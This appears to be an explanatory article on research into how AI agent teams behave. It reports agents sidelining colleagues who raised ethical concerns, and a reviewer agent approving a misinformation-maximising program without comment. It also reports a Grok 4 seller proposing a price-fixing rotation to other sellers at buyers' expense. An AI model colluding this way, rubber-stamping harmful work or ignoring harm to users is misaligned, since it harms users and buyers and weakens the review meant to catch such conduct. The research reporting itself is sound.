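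The team's manager divided the job into parts, and agents with narrow parts, such as financial projections, rarely considered who might be harmed. An agent working alone saw the whole problem. A coding agent on a team could also overlook harm to users if its instructions mention speed and test results but not the users' data. That harm would then not affect the agent's work, even if the company running the team had to pay for all the damage.

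When some agents in a consulting team raised ethical concerns, others ignored their emails and eventually left them out of the discussion. The work moved to the agents that objected least, much as the risky changes in the earlier example all went to the reviewer with the smallest share of the harm. The final proposal could therefore ignore the harm even though several agents had noticed it.

The software teams also had reviewers, who tended to run the existing tests and then approve the work. In one run, an agent designed a program that recommended as much misinformation as possible and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced program itself but approved this one without comment. Shen and colleagues found that more review alone did not close the gap.

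With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between single agents and teams almost disappeared in consulting and sepsis treatment. In the news task, both behaved more ethically than before, but the gap remained. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores whether it worked alone or in a team, and GPT-5 Mini struggled to send the emails in the right format.

The researchers chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so the results don't show how often teams cause harm in ordinary work. They also don't show whether charging for harm would have changed the proposals. But they suggest that a company that has to pay for harm should mention the harm in the instructions for every part of the job, and make sure an agent that objects can reach whoever makes the decision.

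### Cooperation at the buyers' expense

In *Agent Bazaar*, many of the firms run by language models undercut each other until they went bankrupt. Sellers can also agree to keep prices high. In *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, a seller run by Grok 4 proposed that the sellers take turns getting the highest bid. It planned to ask for 90 and told the others to ask for at least 91. It also told another seller to sit out when trading wasn't profitable.

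These are selected examples from 2025 models, and another language model, OpenAI's o3, judged how illegal the behaviour was. They show that a model can propose such a scheme, but not how often it would do so in a real market or whether the sellers would stick to it.

The sellers here faced the same kind of problem as the players in *CoopEval*. Each could gain by undercutting the others, but all would earn more if nobody did. A contract that fined any seller for asking less than the agreed price would solve the sellers' problem, but buyers would pay higher prices. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could help agents collude in this way.
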